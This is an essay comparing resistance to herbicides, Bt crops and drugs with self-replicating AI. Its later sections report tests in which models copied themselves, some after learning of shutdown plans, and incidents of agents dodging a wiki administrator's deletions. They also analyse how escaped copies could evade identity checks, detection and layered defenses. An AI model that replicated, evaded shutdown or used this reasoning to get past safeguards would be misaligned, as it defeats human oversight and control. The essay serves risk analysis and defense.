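### Blackgrass in England

A study of blackgrass, a weed in English wheat fields, seems to suggest the opposite. For *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off* (2020), Comont, Lowe and colleagues collected seeds from 132 fields on 71 farms and tested more than 40,000 plants against three herbicides. In 79 percent of the populations, at least a fifth of the plants survived each herbicide.

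The team sequenced the target genes of 2,574 plants to measure target-site resistance. For metabolic resistance, they measured AmGSTF1, a protein that is more abundant in plants that break herbicides down quickly. They used spray records for 94 of the populations, covering seven years on average, to calculate how many herbicide groups each farmer typically applied on the same day.

Where farmers had mixed herbicides more, fewer plants had target-site resistance to any of the three herbicides, but levels of AmGSTF1 were higher. The link between mixing and better control depended on which kind of resistance the weeds had to each herbicide.

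| Herbicide | Kind of resistance in blackgrass | Survival where farmers mixed more |
|---|---|---|
| Cycloxydim | Target-site | Lower |
| Fenoxaprop | Target-site and metabolic | No clear difference |
| Mesosulfuron | Target-site and metabolic | No clear difference |

Comont and colleagues conclude that mixtures may select against narrow resistance and for broad resistance. They acknowledge that their data don't prove causation. The link between mixing and AmGSTF1 was fairly weak statistically (*p* = 0.04), and the protein marks only some kinds of metabolic resistance. Experiments with other organisms make the conclusion more plausible. For example, single-celled algae exposed to a mixture of herbicides evolved broader resistance than algae exposed to each one separately.

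The English and Illinois results are compatible. A second herbicide kills a plant whose only defense is a changed target for the first, but not one that can break down both. Hager says in the University of Illinois' *Tank-mixing herbicides may not be enough to avoid herbicide resistance* that the Illinois study concerned target-site resistance, and that he knows of no data testing whether mixtures are the best way to avoid metabolic resistance. The cycloxydim result in England, where resistance was entirely target-site, agrees with what he and his colleagues found.

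Mixing also did not make control worse in England, where blackgrass survived fenoxaprop and mesosulfuron about equally well whether farmers had mixed herbicides a little or a lot. The greater danger is that metabolic resistance selected by current mixtures will also protect weeds against future herbicides. Comont and colleagues expect some mixtures to be less prone to this than others, which would make the choice of herbicides to mix more important than their number. Hager recommends adding other methods to keep any surviving weed from producing seed. Refuges would probably help little, because target-site mutations in blackgrass appear to be dominant at field doses.

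### Resistance from the neighbors

Even a good mixture may not protect a single farm for long if resistant pollen and seeds arrive from elsewhere. In *Confronting herbicide resistance with cooperative management*, Evans, Williams and colleagues simulated waterhemp across a landscape about 114 kilometers on each side. Farms used glyphosate alone, in rotation, or in mixtures of up to five herbicide groups. In the simulation, the other herbicides in the mixtures always stayed fully effective.

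The five-group mixture failed after 11.7 years on average when each farm chose its own method, hardly later than the other methods, but it lasted 22.5 years when about a hundred neighboring farms all used it. Mixtures generally did better than rotation, but only when farms coordinated. A method counted as having failed once half the fields using it contained at least one plant with a resistance gene, which can happen long before the farmer loses any yield.

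The real Illinois fields don't fit this picture well, because being close to a field with resistant weeds was not an important predictor of resistance. The model may exaggerate the effect of neighbors, since it let pollen travel farther than field measurements suggest. It also started with resistance genes present in 11 percent of fields.

### Dicamba and glyphosate in 2025 and 2026

Stacked crops are useful only while farmers may legally spray the herbicides those crops tolerate. Dicamba can drift and damage other plants, and in 2020 and 2024 federal courts struck down the EPA's approvals for spraying it over tolerant crops. Farmers therefore could not spray it over these crops in 2025, as Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* explains. Where weeds already resisted glyphosate, growers of dicamba-tolerant soybeans had to rely on glufosinate, if their variety tolerated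 it, or on older herbicides.

The EPA approved dicamba again on February 6, 2026, for use on soybeans and cotton that tolerate it. The approval lasts two growing seasons, halves the amount farmers may use each year and restricts spraying in hot weather, according to The New Lede's *US EPA reapproves the controversial herbicide dicamba*. The EPA had said that the main targets would be Palmer amaranth and waterhemp. Bayer sells its version as Stryax, which also needed approval from individual states. In September the Center for Biological Diversity, which opposes the approval, sued for records of how the agency made its decision.

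Glyphosate's legal position became more secure on June 25, 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled for its maker in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. Under the ruling, states can't require a cancer warning that the EPA does not require on the label (National Law Review, *Roundup®, FIFRA, and Federal Uniformity*, 2026). Bayer, which owns Monsanto, had warned that the cost of lawsuits could force it to stop making the herbicide.

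## Missed doses, skipped refuges and other failures to follow the plan

In the simulated Illinois landscape, a five-group herbicide mixture lasted almost twice as long when about a hundred neighboring farms all used it. A farmer who pays for the extra herbicides therefore also gives some protection to neighbors, including those who don't pay. Refuges and drug treatment have the same problem. Growers lose yield in a refuge, and patients put up with side effects long after they feel well, while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise face resistant pests or infections. Álvarez-Alfageme, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Managing resistance evolution to transgenic Bt maize in corn borers in Spain*, note that some governments treat the susceptibility of pests as a common good.

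### Two farmers, two refuges

Suppose two neighbors grow Bt corn. A refuge costs the farmer who plants it $2,000 in lost yield, but it saves each farmer $1,500 by delaying resistance.

| | Neighbor plants a refuge | Neighbor plants none |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer plants a refuge | Farmer gains $1,000 | Farmer loses $500 |
| Farmer plants none | Farmer gains $1,500 | Farmer gains nothing |

The farmer is $500 better off without a refuge, whatever the neighbor does. If both farmers reason this way, neither plants one and each misses out on $1,000. If ten farms share the same $3,000 benefit, each farmer gets back only $300 of the $2,000 spent on a refuge and has even less reason to plant one.

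A fine can change this, but only if farmers expect to pay it. If inspectors visit one farm in 50, the fine has to exceed $25,000 to outweigh a $500 saving.

Patients have a stronger reason to follow the plan, because they are the first to suffer if treatment fails. They miss doses mostly because they forget, can't afford the drugs, dislike the side effects or feel better.

### When one drug outlasts the others

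Missed doses can leave only one drug working for a time, just as poor penetration can leave only one working in part of the body. Suppose a patient takes drugs A and B once a day, and each dose raises both to 16 times the lowest level that stops the virus. Drug A's level halves every 6 hours, so it works for 24 hours. Drug B's level halves every 48 hours, so it works for eight days. If the patient misses one dose, drug B acts alone for a day, and if a week passes between doses, it acts alone for six days. After eight days without a dose, neither drug works, and even susceptible virus can grow back.

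The HIV drugs efavirenz and nevirapine, both from the NNRTI class, leave the body slowly, and a single mutation can make the virus highly resistant to them. Pregnant women have taken one dose of nevirapine to protect their babies from infection, but even one dose of an NNRTI can lead to resistant virus (UCSF, 2006). In Shiri and Welte's model (*Transient antiretroviral therapy selecting for common HIV-1 mutations*, 2008), such a short course also made rarer mutations appear sooner, because it increased the number of cells in which they could arise.

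The pattern of missed doses matters as well as their number. *Not All Missed Doses Are the Same* used pill bottles that recorded each opening, and linked the virus's return in patients taking NNRTIs to long interruptions rather than scattered missed doses.

But the slow disappearance of NNRTIs from the body may not be what causes resistance to them. Feder and colleagues describe an observational study in which some patients who interrupted treatment kept taking shorter-lived drugs until the NNRTI had gone. This did not lower their risk of resistance. Pennings has proposed instead that the virus population grows during the interruption and produces mutants, which the drugs select when treatment resumes.

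### Why the worst adherence need not be the most dangerous

HIV can become resistant only if it replicates while there is enough drug to favor resistant mutants. The virus has little chance to replicate in patients who take every dose, and the mutants have no advantage in patients who take hardly any. The risk of resistance should therefore peak somewhere in between. For older protease inhibitors, *Modeling the HIV protease inhibitor adherence-resistance curve* put the peak at 87 percent of doses taken, and *Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy* put it at 70 to 80 percent.

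The effect of missed doses on resistance depends heavily on the type of drug. *Adherence as a Predictor of the Development of Class-Specific Resistance Mutations* (von Wyl, Klimkait and colleagues, 2013) followed 314 people in Switzerland who were starting either an NNRTI or a protease inhibitor boosted with ritonavir, which keeps the inhibitor's level up. All also took other HIV drugs.

| Doses taken, by patients' own account | New resistance mutations, NNRTI group | New resistance mutations, boosted protease inhibitor group |
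|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31 of 108 (29%) | 10 of 113 (9%) |
| 95–99% | 12 of 28 (43%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| Under 95% | 13 of 26 (50%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |

These rates are higher than in patients generally, because the study included only people who had a resistance test during treatment, and doctors mostly order such tests when they can detect the virus. Only ten people reported taking less than 85 percent of their doses, too few to show whether the risk falls again at very low adherence. Resistance in the study was much rarer with boosted protease inhibitors. None of the 21 people in that group who took the fewest doses developed resistance to the protease inhibitor itself.

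*Antiretroviral dynamics determines HIV evolution and predicts therapy outcome* (Rosenbloom, Hill and colleagues, 2012) explains this difference with a model. Boosted protease inhibitors have steep dose-response curves and leave the body fairly quickly, so after a missed dose their levels soon fall through the mutant selection window to where susceptible virus can grow too. Treatment can therefore fail in a patient who misses many doses even though the virus is still susceptible, and the same drug may work again if the patient takes it regularly.

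*Transmission Patterns of HIV-Subtypes A/AE versus B* argues that the model doesn't explain why treatment regularly fails with no detectable resistance mutations, since the accompanying drugs should select for resistance once the protease inhibitor is gone.

In some groups of patients, those with the worst adherence do have the most resistance. *Adherence to antiretroviral therapy and drug resistance impact evolving viral suppression* studied children and adolescents in western Kenya who had been infected with HIV around birth. Among the 91 in its analysis of resistance, mutations were most numerous in those who opened their pill bottles least often. However, the bottles recorded only recent behavior, and the mutations may have accumulated over many years.

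### Combined pills and supervised treatment

A pill that contains the whole combination keeps patients from taking one drug without the others. But if the drugs leave the body at different speeds, a patient who misses a dose can still end up with only one of them active. Rosenbloom's model predicted that some single-pill combinations, but not all, would prevent HIV resistance however badly patients took them.

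Combined tuberculosis pills are more convenient than separate ones but have not proved more effective. A 2016 Cochrane review of 13 randomized trials found similar rates of treatment failure, relapse and death with combined and separate pills. Patients in trials probably take separate pills more reliably than patients elsewhere, so the trials may understate the benefit of combined pills.

Directly observed treatment, in which another person watches the patient swallow each dose, became a central part of the WHO's tuberculosis strategy in the 1990s, but randomized trials of it have mostly been disappointing. In a South African trial published in 1998, treatment succeeded in 54 percent of observed patients and 60 percent of those who took their pills unsupervised. In Pakistan, the cure rate was 64 percent when health workers watched, 55 percent when family members did and 62 percent when nobody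 did. A 2015 Cochrane review of 11 trials with 5,662 participants found little or no improvement in cure or treatment completion.

These trials measured cure, not resistance. The best-known evidence that supervision reduces resistance comes from Tarrant County, Texas, which switched to observed treatment for nearly all patients in 1986. The share of patients whose bacteria became resistant during or after treatment fell from 14 to 2.1 percent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in the tuberculosis program may have contributed. Supervision can also lead some patients to stop coming, because they may lose wages when they have to travel to a clinic for every dose.

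### Malaria

Artemisinins, which are derived from sweet wormwood, kill malaria parasites faster than any older drug, but they leave the blood within hours. Patients who take an artemisinin alone need about seven days of treatment, but they often stop once the fever has gone. Doctors therefore give it for three days with a slower partner drug, such as lumefantrine, which stays in the body for days or weeks.

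The partner drug acts alone after the artemisinin is gone, but by then few parasites should remain. Three days of treatment cover about two of the parasite's 48-hour growth cycles. If a patient has a trillion parasites and the artemisinin reduces them 10,000-fold per cycle, only 10,000 remain for the partner drug to kill. If partial resistance lowers the reduction to 100-fold per cycle, 100 million remain, so resistance to the partner drug has far more chances to arise. Where malaria is common, a mosquito can also infect the patient again while only the partner drug is left.

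In 2006 the WHO asked drug companies to stop selling artemisinin pills without a partner drug, and in 2007 the World Health Assembly urged governments to end these sales. By the WHO's count, the number of countries that allowed them fell from 55 in 2008 to 9 in 2013. The campaign changed what patients could buy, so it didn't rely on patients knowing why they needed two drugs. But it came too late for western Cambodia, where pharmacies had sold artemisinins alone for years and researchers reported partial resistance in 2008 and 2009.

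Resistance to the partner drug piperaquine followed in Southeast Asia. In a trial published in 2020, dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine cured only 48 percent of patients in Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam, compared with 98 percent when mefloquine was added. Adding amodiaquine to artemether–lumefantrine made almost no difference (98 percent against 97 percent), because the first two drugs still worked. A health service that adopts a triple combination early therefore buys more drugs and exposes patients to possible side effects now, mostly to benefit future patients.

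Partial resistance has since appeared in Africa, where 95 percent of malaria deaths occur. Al Hosani's *Science can accelerate malaria control* lists it as confirmed in Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania and suspected in Ethiopia, Sudan, Namibia and Zambia. These countries probably account for the figure of at least eight in TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*, which cites the WHO's latest annual report.

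allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Growing Malaria Drug Resistance Posing Threat to Frontline Treatment* (August 2026) reports that a nationwide genetic survey found mutations linked to partial resistance. GMJ News' *Artemisinin Resistance Surges in East Africa, Threatening Malaria Treatment Efficacy* (2026) describes an Imperial College London study that maps the spread of resistance across East Africa and warns of treatment failures if it continues. The African mutations arose in countries that already used drug combinations as standard treatment, so ending the sale of single drugs was not enough to prevent them.

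With partial resistance to artemisinin, malaria treatment still works but takes longer. Ndubuisi, in *How do you solve a serious problem like the malaria scourge*, points out that slower treatment is dangerous where patients already struggle to finish a course. Al Hosani reports that ganaplacide–lumefantrine, a possible replacement that contains no artemisinin, cured 97.4 percent of patients in preliminary results from its final-stage trial.

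### How many growers plant refuges

The first Bt corn rules for most of the United States required a refuge of at least 20 percent. In 2002, only 79 percent of Bt corn farmers in ten Midwestern states planted one that large, and compliance was lowest on farms with under 200 acres of corn. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, later obtained the seed industry's annual compliance reports through a freedom-of-information request. Its report, *Complacency on the Farm*, concluded that about one in four growers broke at least one refuge rule in 2008.

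Seed companies must survey growers, check farms and report the results every year, according to EPA (2024). In 2011 they began focusing farm checks on growers who seemed to have bought too little refuge seed. In Ag Proud's *Report shows increased refuge compliance in 2012*, an industry representative says that the vast majority of growers caught breaking the refuge rules in 2011 complied the next year. This suggests that checks can change the behavior of the growers they reach, although the industry was assessing its own program and had no comparison group.

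Spain and Portugal also require a 20 percent refuge within 750 meters of the Bt corn, but Spain exempts growers with less than 5 hectares of it. García, García-Benítez and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Insect Resistance to Bt Maize in the European Union*, put compliance above 90 percent in Spain since 2015 and at 100 percent in Portugal. Both figures come from questionnaires, and growers who skip a refuge have a reason not to admit it.

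The two corn pests that Spain monitors are still susceptible, but compliance with refuge rules may not be the main reason. Even in northeastern Spain, where Bt corn is most common, 36 percent of the corn in 2021 was ordinary corn, though it was not always close enough to serve as a refuge. Álvarez-Alfageme and colleagues warn that resistance genes in the Mediterranean corn borer may already be more common than the strategy allows. The best estimate of their frequency is 0.0036, above the recommended maximum of 0.001, but it is based on a single resistance gene found by testing 137 insect families.

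In India, companies supplied a small separate packet of ordinary cotton seed with each packet of Bt seed. Farmers had to give up land and labor to plant the ordinary seed, and field researchers reported that few did.

Compliance can be high where growers expect to benefit and somebody checks. *Genetically Engineered Crops* reports rates near 100 percent in Australian cotton and 91 percent in Canada. Australian growers had nearly lost their industry to insecticide resistance in the 1990s, and they could choose among several kinds of refuge. The review attributes Canada's rate to education and audits. Local gaps can remain even when national compliance is high, as may have happened in Nova Scotia.

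### Refuge seed in the bag

Companies can keep growers from skipping the refuge by mixing ordinary seed into every bag of Bt seed. For corn with two or more toxins, American regulators accept a mixture with 5 percent ordinary seed in much of the country. Seed World reports that the share of growers planting only such mixtures rose from 18 percent in 2013 to 47 percent in 2014. India has also moved to mixed packets for cotton.

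The drawback is that larvae move between plants. A susceptible larva that hatches on an ordinary plant and crawls to a Bt plant may die, so the refuge produces fewer susceptible insects than its size suggests. A larva with one copy of a resistance gene may feed on both kinds of plant, receive only part of the dose and survive, which makes resistance less recessive.

The second effect can do far more harm. In the one-gene model used earlier, with a 5 percent refuge and fully recessive resistance, a resistance gene at a frequency of 0.001 becomes about 2 percent more common in one generation. If movement reduces the effective refuge to 3 percent, the increase is only about 3 percent. But if the refuge stays at 5 percent and 2 percent of larvae with one copy of the gene survive on the Bt plants, the gene becomes about 40 percent more common.

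Whether to use a mixture therefore depends on the pest. It can help against western corn rootworm, whose adults often mate close to where they emerge. Sappington considers it problematic for the European corn borer because most moths leave their home field before mating. Older larvae of the Mediterranean corn borer move between plants, so a mixture could be risky in Spain.

Built-in refuges are also smaller than separate blocks. Regulators accept a mixture with 5 percent refuge because an insect has to survive several toxins, but this helps little where pests already resist some of them. If three-quarters of growers planted a 20 percent block and the rest planted none, refuges would still cover 15 percent of the area, three times as much as with the mixture. But some farms would then have no refuge at all, and resistant insects there could mate with each other.

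In the cotton-growing South, corn growers still have to plant a separate refuge, because Bt corn and Bt cotton expose some of the same pests to similar toxins. NC State's *How Social Science Helps Keep Bugs Off Corn* (2026) reports that growers have trouble finding high-yielding non-Bt corn seed, that enforcement is weak, and that seed companies have little incentive to promote refuge seed. In it, the entomologist Dominic Reisig argues that policy has placed all the responsibility on growers and neglected the system that shapes their choices. Better non-Bt seed would reduce the cost of a refuge. In the two-farmer example, that cost would only have to fall from $2,000 to below $1,500 to make planting a refuge profitable.

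## Which conditions would hold for self-replicating AI

Refuges and drug combinations slow resistance only under certain conditions, which biologists can state and often measure. Some of these conditions might also hold for a self-replicating AI lineage, meaning an AI agent that runs outside its developer's control and the copies descended from it. An agent is an AI model with software that lets it act on a computer as well as answer questions. To replicate, it has to copy its weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, to another machine and run them there.

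In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, called this danger "rogue replication". In its scenario, agents obtain computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that once an agent has copied itself, defenders have to disable every copy.

### What models can do in tests

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves to a device they already had access to. Some of the successful models were small enough to run on a personal computer. The same year, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The models could do many of the steps but struggled to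 pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably.

Air and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model also had to gain access to the second machine. The table shows how results changed between releases.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
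| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. These models also can't access their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, rather than themselves. Open-weight models trying to copy themselves succeeded in up to 33 percent of runs, and one produced a chain of three copies after a single instruction.

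The test machines lacked the defenses that real companies use. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a test would be finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips, which few servers on the internet have. Nearly all the runs also began with an instruction to replicate. Pan and colleagues saw some copying without one, in a scenario where the system learned of plans to shut it down. UK AISI, however, has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

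### Has it happened outside tests?

By the end of October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population of AI copies. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote on October 9 that agents had already broken into other systems and out of the environments meant to contain them, but that full escape was still hypothetical, though perhaps near. Three weeks later, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had warned that self-replicating AI was coming soon.

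In several incidents in 2026, agents were active where nobody had intended them to be. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes models that reached real systems because a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The models' instructions had presented the environment as simulated and offline.

Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* describes automated accounts that filled an old German wiki with messages to one another. At the peak, they created about 400 pages a day, while the administrator deleted about 100. When the agents found that he was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they began some titles with "ZZZ". The researchers who discovered the activity believe the agents came from OpenAI's internal experiments, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

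Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that a fleet of agents probed a map service's protected systems while trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. The agents ran on Tencent's cloud, and Tencent traced their activity to evaluations of other companies' models.

None of these accounts describes agents that copied their own weights and kept the copies running. The Tencent agents, at least, ran on a known company's machines, so the company could presumably switch them off. But the public record may be incomplete, since the researchers who found the Tencent fleet suspect there are other fleets.

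### The dispute in *PNAS*

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal *PNAS* that AI systems might soon undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes.

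*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, much as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics and pests to pesticides. It adds that AI could evolve faster than organisms, because a copy can inherit what its parent learned and improvements can come from design instead of random mutation.

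The philosopher Maarten Boudry had already criticized a related argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, that competition would favor selfish AI. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, changes are small and undirected, and offspring inherit only from their parents. The more that intelligent agents choose the changes and the survivors, the weaker the reason to expect selfishness. Dog breeders, for example, often selected for obedience. An AI remains domesticated, in this sense, as long as people control its reproduction. A domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could develop a lethal one in the same way.

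Boudry then wrote to *PNAS* that AI was "domesticated, not feral", a case he sets out at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He agrees that attempts to eradicate AI that was reproducing in the wild would select for evasion and probably never fully succeed, but he doesn't think current methods are close to producing such a population. Even the self-improving coding agents that Müller's team discusses reproduce according to tests that people chose. If some AI did escape, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe.

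That comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves note, most computer viruses reproduce without any source of variation. The history of these viruses mainly shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep up with a lineage that improves its own methods.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that human control of breeding can fail too, because developers can judge increasingly complex systems only by how they behave, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They cite the experiments by Pan's and Air's teams as evidence that the danger is close, but acknowledge that evolution did not produce the abilities those experiments found. They also argue that, as a precaution, regulators should prepare for society's collapse if some experts think it could happen.

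The replication tests suggest that AI systems are quickly gaining the technical means to copy themselves. But they don't show a population in which systems that are better at escaping leave more descendants, so Boudry still seems right about the present.

Imperfect control does not always lead to resistance, because selection favors escape only if some individuals can escape and pass the ability on. Triple therapy for HIV is imperfect, yet most patients on it never develop resistance, and Bt corn controlled the European corn borer for two decades before anyone reported practical resistance. So it matters how far AI copies would meet the premises of the multiplication argument. Nobody has tested this, so the answers are inferences from biology and a few measurements.

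The main candidate defenses are protecting weights from theft, requiring identity checks by hosting and payment companies, and detecting copies so that providers can shut them down. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose others, such as barring agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own and giving each approved version a signature that its developer can revoke.

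### How rare would a successful copy be?

Bacteria vary through mutation, but computers copy files almost perfectly. Boudry and Friederich point out that it isn't clear where most of the variation among AI systems would come from. If all copies were identical and always acted alike, a safeguard would stop either all of them or none, however many there were.

Identical models don't always act alike. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the same model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A copy that got past a safeguard by luck could record what had worked and pass the record to its descendants. One lucky attempt could then have the same effect as a mutation, and the number of attempts would matter more than the number of copies.

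AI copies may also succeed far more often than bacteria develop resistance mutations. Mutations that cause resistance to tuberculosis drugs arise between once in a million and once in a billion cell divisions. Nobody has published comparable figures for AI copies facing real safeguards, but the best models succeeded in a third or more of runs against undefended test machines.

Suppose that each of three independent safeguards stops 90 percent of attempts. One attempt in 1,000 gets past all three, so after 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. To reduce that chance to about 0.1 percent, defenders would need six such safeguards, or three that each stop 99 percent. In the worked example for bacteria, two drugs kept the chance of failure below 0.1 percent against a billion cells.

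### One skill against several checks

Safeguards multiply in this way only if a copy that gets past one is no better at getting past the others. A stolen identity might satisfy both a hosting company and a payment service, just as one bacterial pump can expel two antibiotics. A human accomplice could defeat even more checks at once. UK AISI noted in 2025 that human assistance might supply the abilities that the models it tested lacked.

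General ability is a broader threat to the independence of safeguards. Müller's team expects selection for intelligence to make AI better at deceiving people and escaping control. A more capable model would then probably do better against every safeguard that can be beaten by outwitting someone, much as a weed with metabolic resistance can survive several unrelated herbicides. Safeguards should be closer to independent if defeating them takes quite different abilities, or if persuasion cannot change them.

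### Meeting the safeguards one after another

Drugs in a combination act at the same time, but an AI copy would normally face safeguards one after another. Its weights have to leave the developer's servers, a host has to accept it, and then it has to avoid detection.

Giving drugs one after another fails because the survivors multiply in between, but stolen weights can't multiply without a computer to run on. Checks by hosts and protection against theft could therefore still work as a combination if the thief has no suitable machine. Detection is different because a copy can reproduce until somebody finds it. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests. They cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

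As in HIV treatment, the population shrinks if each member produces fewer than one new member on average. In an invented example, a copy tries to rent five machines a day, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and the provider shuts the copy down after ten days. The copy leaves 2.5 new copies on average, so the population grows. If the provider shuts it down after two days, it leaves 0.5 and the population shrinks. But if one attempt in five succeeded, the copy would leave two even with the faster shutdown, and the population would grow. A secure combination of safeguards has to keep the average below one even for copies that have defeated one of the safeguards.

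### Places that the safeguards miss

A hosting company that doesn't check its customers, or a country that ignores takedown requests, would correspond to a sanctuary site. If a host didn't check its customers but still removed copies on request, copies there would face only one effective safeguard, just as HIV may face only one drug in part of the body. Copies that learned to avoid detection could multiply there, then make many attempts to get through identity checks elsewhere.

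For HIV, the model by Moreno-Gamez and colleagues implies that even a very small one-drug zone can be dangerous. The model's threshold can't be applied to AI because it depends on the mutation rate and on how much resistance slows growth, and nobody knows either for AI copies. But a small hosting company could support only a limited number of copies, because they need suitable chips.

Some gaps would remain even if every company were careful. Identity checks by hosts don't stop a copy from running on a private computer, and both Pan's and Air's teams found successful models small enough for consumer hardware. Open-weight models lack protection against theft from the start, and Air and colleagues add that users can remove the models' safety training by training them further. A lineage that began with such a model would resemble tuberculosis that already resists one of the drugs when treatment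 begins.

In the HIV model, leaving a harmless part of the infection untreated was sometimes safer than treating it with only one drug. This probably doesn't carry over to AI, because copies in an unpoliced country could still cause harm elsewhere through the internet. Closing the gap raises the same problem as refuges do, because a hosting company that checks its customers bears the expense and may lose some of them, while much of the benefit goes to others.

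### Stored weights as a latent reservoir

A model's weights can be stored on a disk without being run. The larger open-weight model in Air and colleagues' tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. They list large transfers, network scanning and unusual use of chips among the signs of replication, but a stored file should produce none of these once the transfer is over.

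Stored copies of a self-replicating AI would resemble the latent reservoir of HIV. Shutting down every running copy would not prove that the lineage was gone, so the safeguards would have to stay in place indefinitely. For an open-weight model, the reservoir would include every copy anyone had downloaded.

Two differences favor the defenders. An infected cell can become active by itself, while a stored file needs a person or another program to start it. Stored weights also don't change, so a copy restarted after several years would face newer safeguards with old abilities, unless it could quickly acquire better ones.

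### Shared code as a plasmid

A copy could improve its abilities by taking code from elsewhere. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other lineages. In that account, a language model might predict which functions it needs to survive and then find code that provides them. One package could contain ways to defeat several safeguards, just as one plasmid can carry resistance to several drugs.

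Boudry and Friederich see such sharing as a reason to doubt that AI evolution will be strongly Darwinian, because it mixes the lines of descent on which natural selection works. They may be right, but that would not help defenders much. Plasmids also mix lines of descent among bacteria, and they are one of the main reasons that antibiotic combinations fail.

The wiki agents are a modest example of sharing. Some were apparently answering test questions under time limits, and they left answers for other agents, so an agent could use a solution that neither it nor its parent had found. New abilities can also come from developers. The rise from 6 to 81 percent between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came from a company training new models, not from selection among escaped copies. If someone stole or released a newer model, a lineage could gain many abilities at once.

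Of all the premises, the absence of ready-made resistance from outside looks the least likely to hold.

### Why a refuge would not help

Insect refuges depend on mating and on resistance being recessive. AI copies reproduce without mating and have no paired genes, so they can't carry a recessive trait. A copy that can evade a safeguard passes on that ability in full, whatever other copies are nearby.

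An unpoliced zone would therefore be a sanctuary. As with clonal pests, it could reverse the spread of evasion only if evasion slowed a copy's growth enough there. If the slowdown were 10 percent, the zone would have to cover more than 91 percent of the available machines. The slowdown may be even smaller, since software can carry a tool without running it.

Developers sometimes merge the weights of two models, and Müller's team suggests treating merged models as genetic material. Merging still wouldn't make a refuge work, because an AI copy, unlike an insect, doesn't need a partner to reproduce, and its unmerged descendants would keep the ability in full. Merging might also combine abilities that arose in separate lineages.

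### Competition for computing power

Adaptive therapy for cancer relies on competition instead of mating. Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems that copy themselves without supervision to compete for computing time and money. In principle, defenders could therefore leave easily detected copies running to use up resources that evasive copies need.

As in the tumor example, sparing the susceptible population works well only when it takes up most of the available room. Escaped copies would therefore have to use most of the computing power within their reach, which would itself be a disaster. Every spared copy could also keep testing the safeguards, and a susceptible copy could become evasive by taking in shared code, which a susceptible cancer cell can't do.

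Legitimate users are better competitors against evasive copies than other copies deliberately left running. Boudry notes that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI, and ordinary demand for computing already has some of this effect, because it occupies machines and keeps prices up. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for the single chip that the smaller open-weight models need. At that price, a copy would have to earn about $700 to $1,400 a month to keep running, and more to pay for another copy. This pressure slows all copies that rent their computing, including evasive ones. It doesn't affect a copy on a hijacked machine, because the machine's owner pays the bill.

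## Whether layered defenses hold against an adversary that plans

A bacterium that resists only one drug of a combination is killed by the other, so its resistance is lost. An AI agent that can test safeguards separately loses much less when an attempt fails, because it can keep what it learned about one safeguard while working on the next. This is the main difference between blind mutation and an adversary that plans, and it matters for layered defenses, also called defense in depth, in which harm occurs only if several safeguards all fail.

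### A million tries or three hundred

Suppose three layers protect a system, and a random try gets past any one of them 1 time in 100. An adversary that has to beat all three in a single try, and learns nothing from its failures, needs about 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 tries on average. An adversary that can solve the layers one at a time needs about 100 tries for each, or 300 in total.

| Layers | Average tries, all at once without feedback | Average tries, one by one |
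|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 |

If a try gets past any given layer with probability *p* and there are *k* layers, a blind adversary that must pass every layer in the same try needs 1/*p*ᵏ tries on average. A planner that can pass the layers one at a time needs *k*/*p*. Each new layer multiplies the blind adversary's average by 1/*p* but only adds 1/*p* tries to the planner's. With three layers and *p* = 0.01, the blind adversary has a 0.03 percent chance of having succeeded after 300 tries, and the planner has a 58 percent chance.

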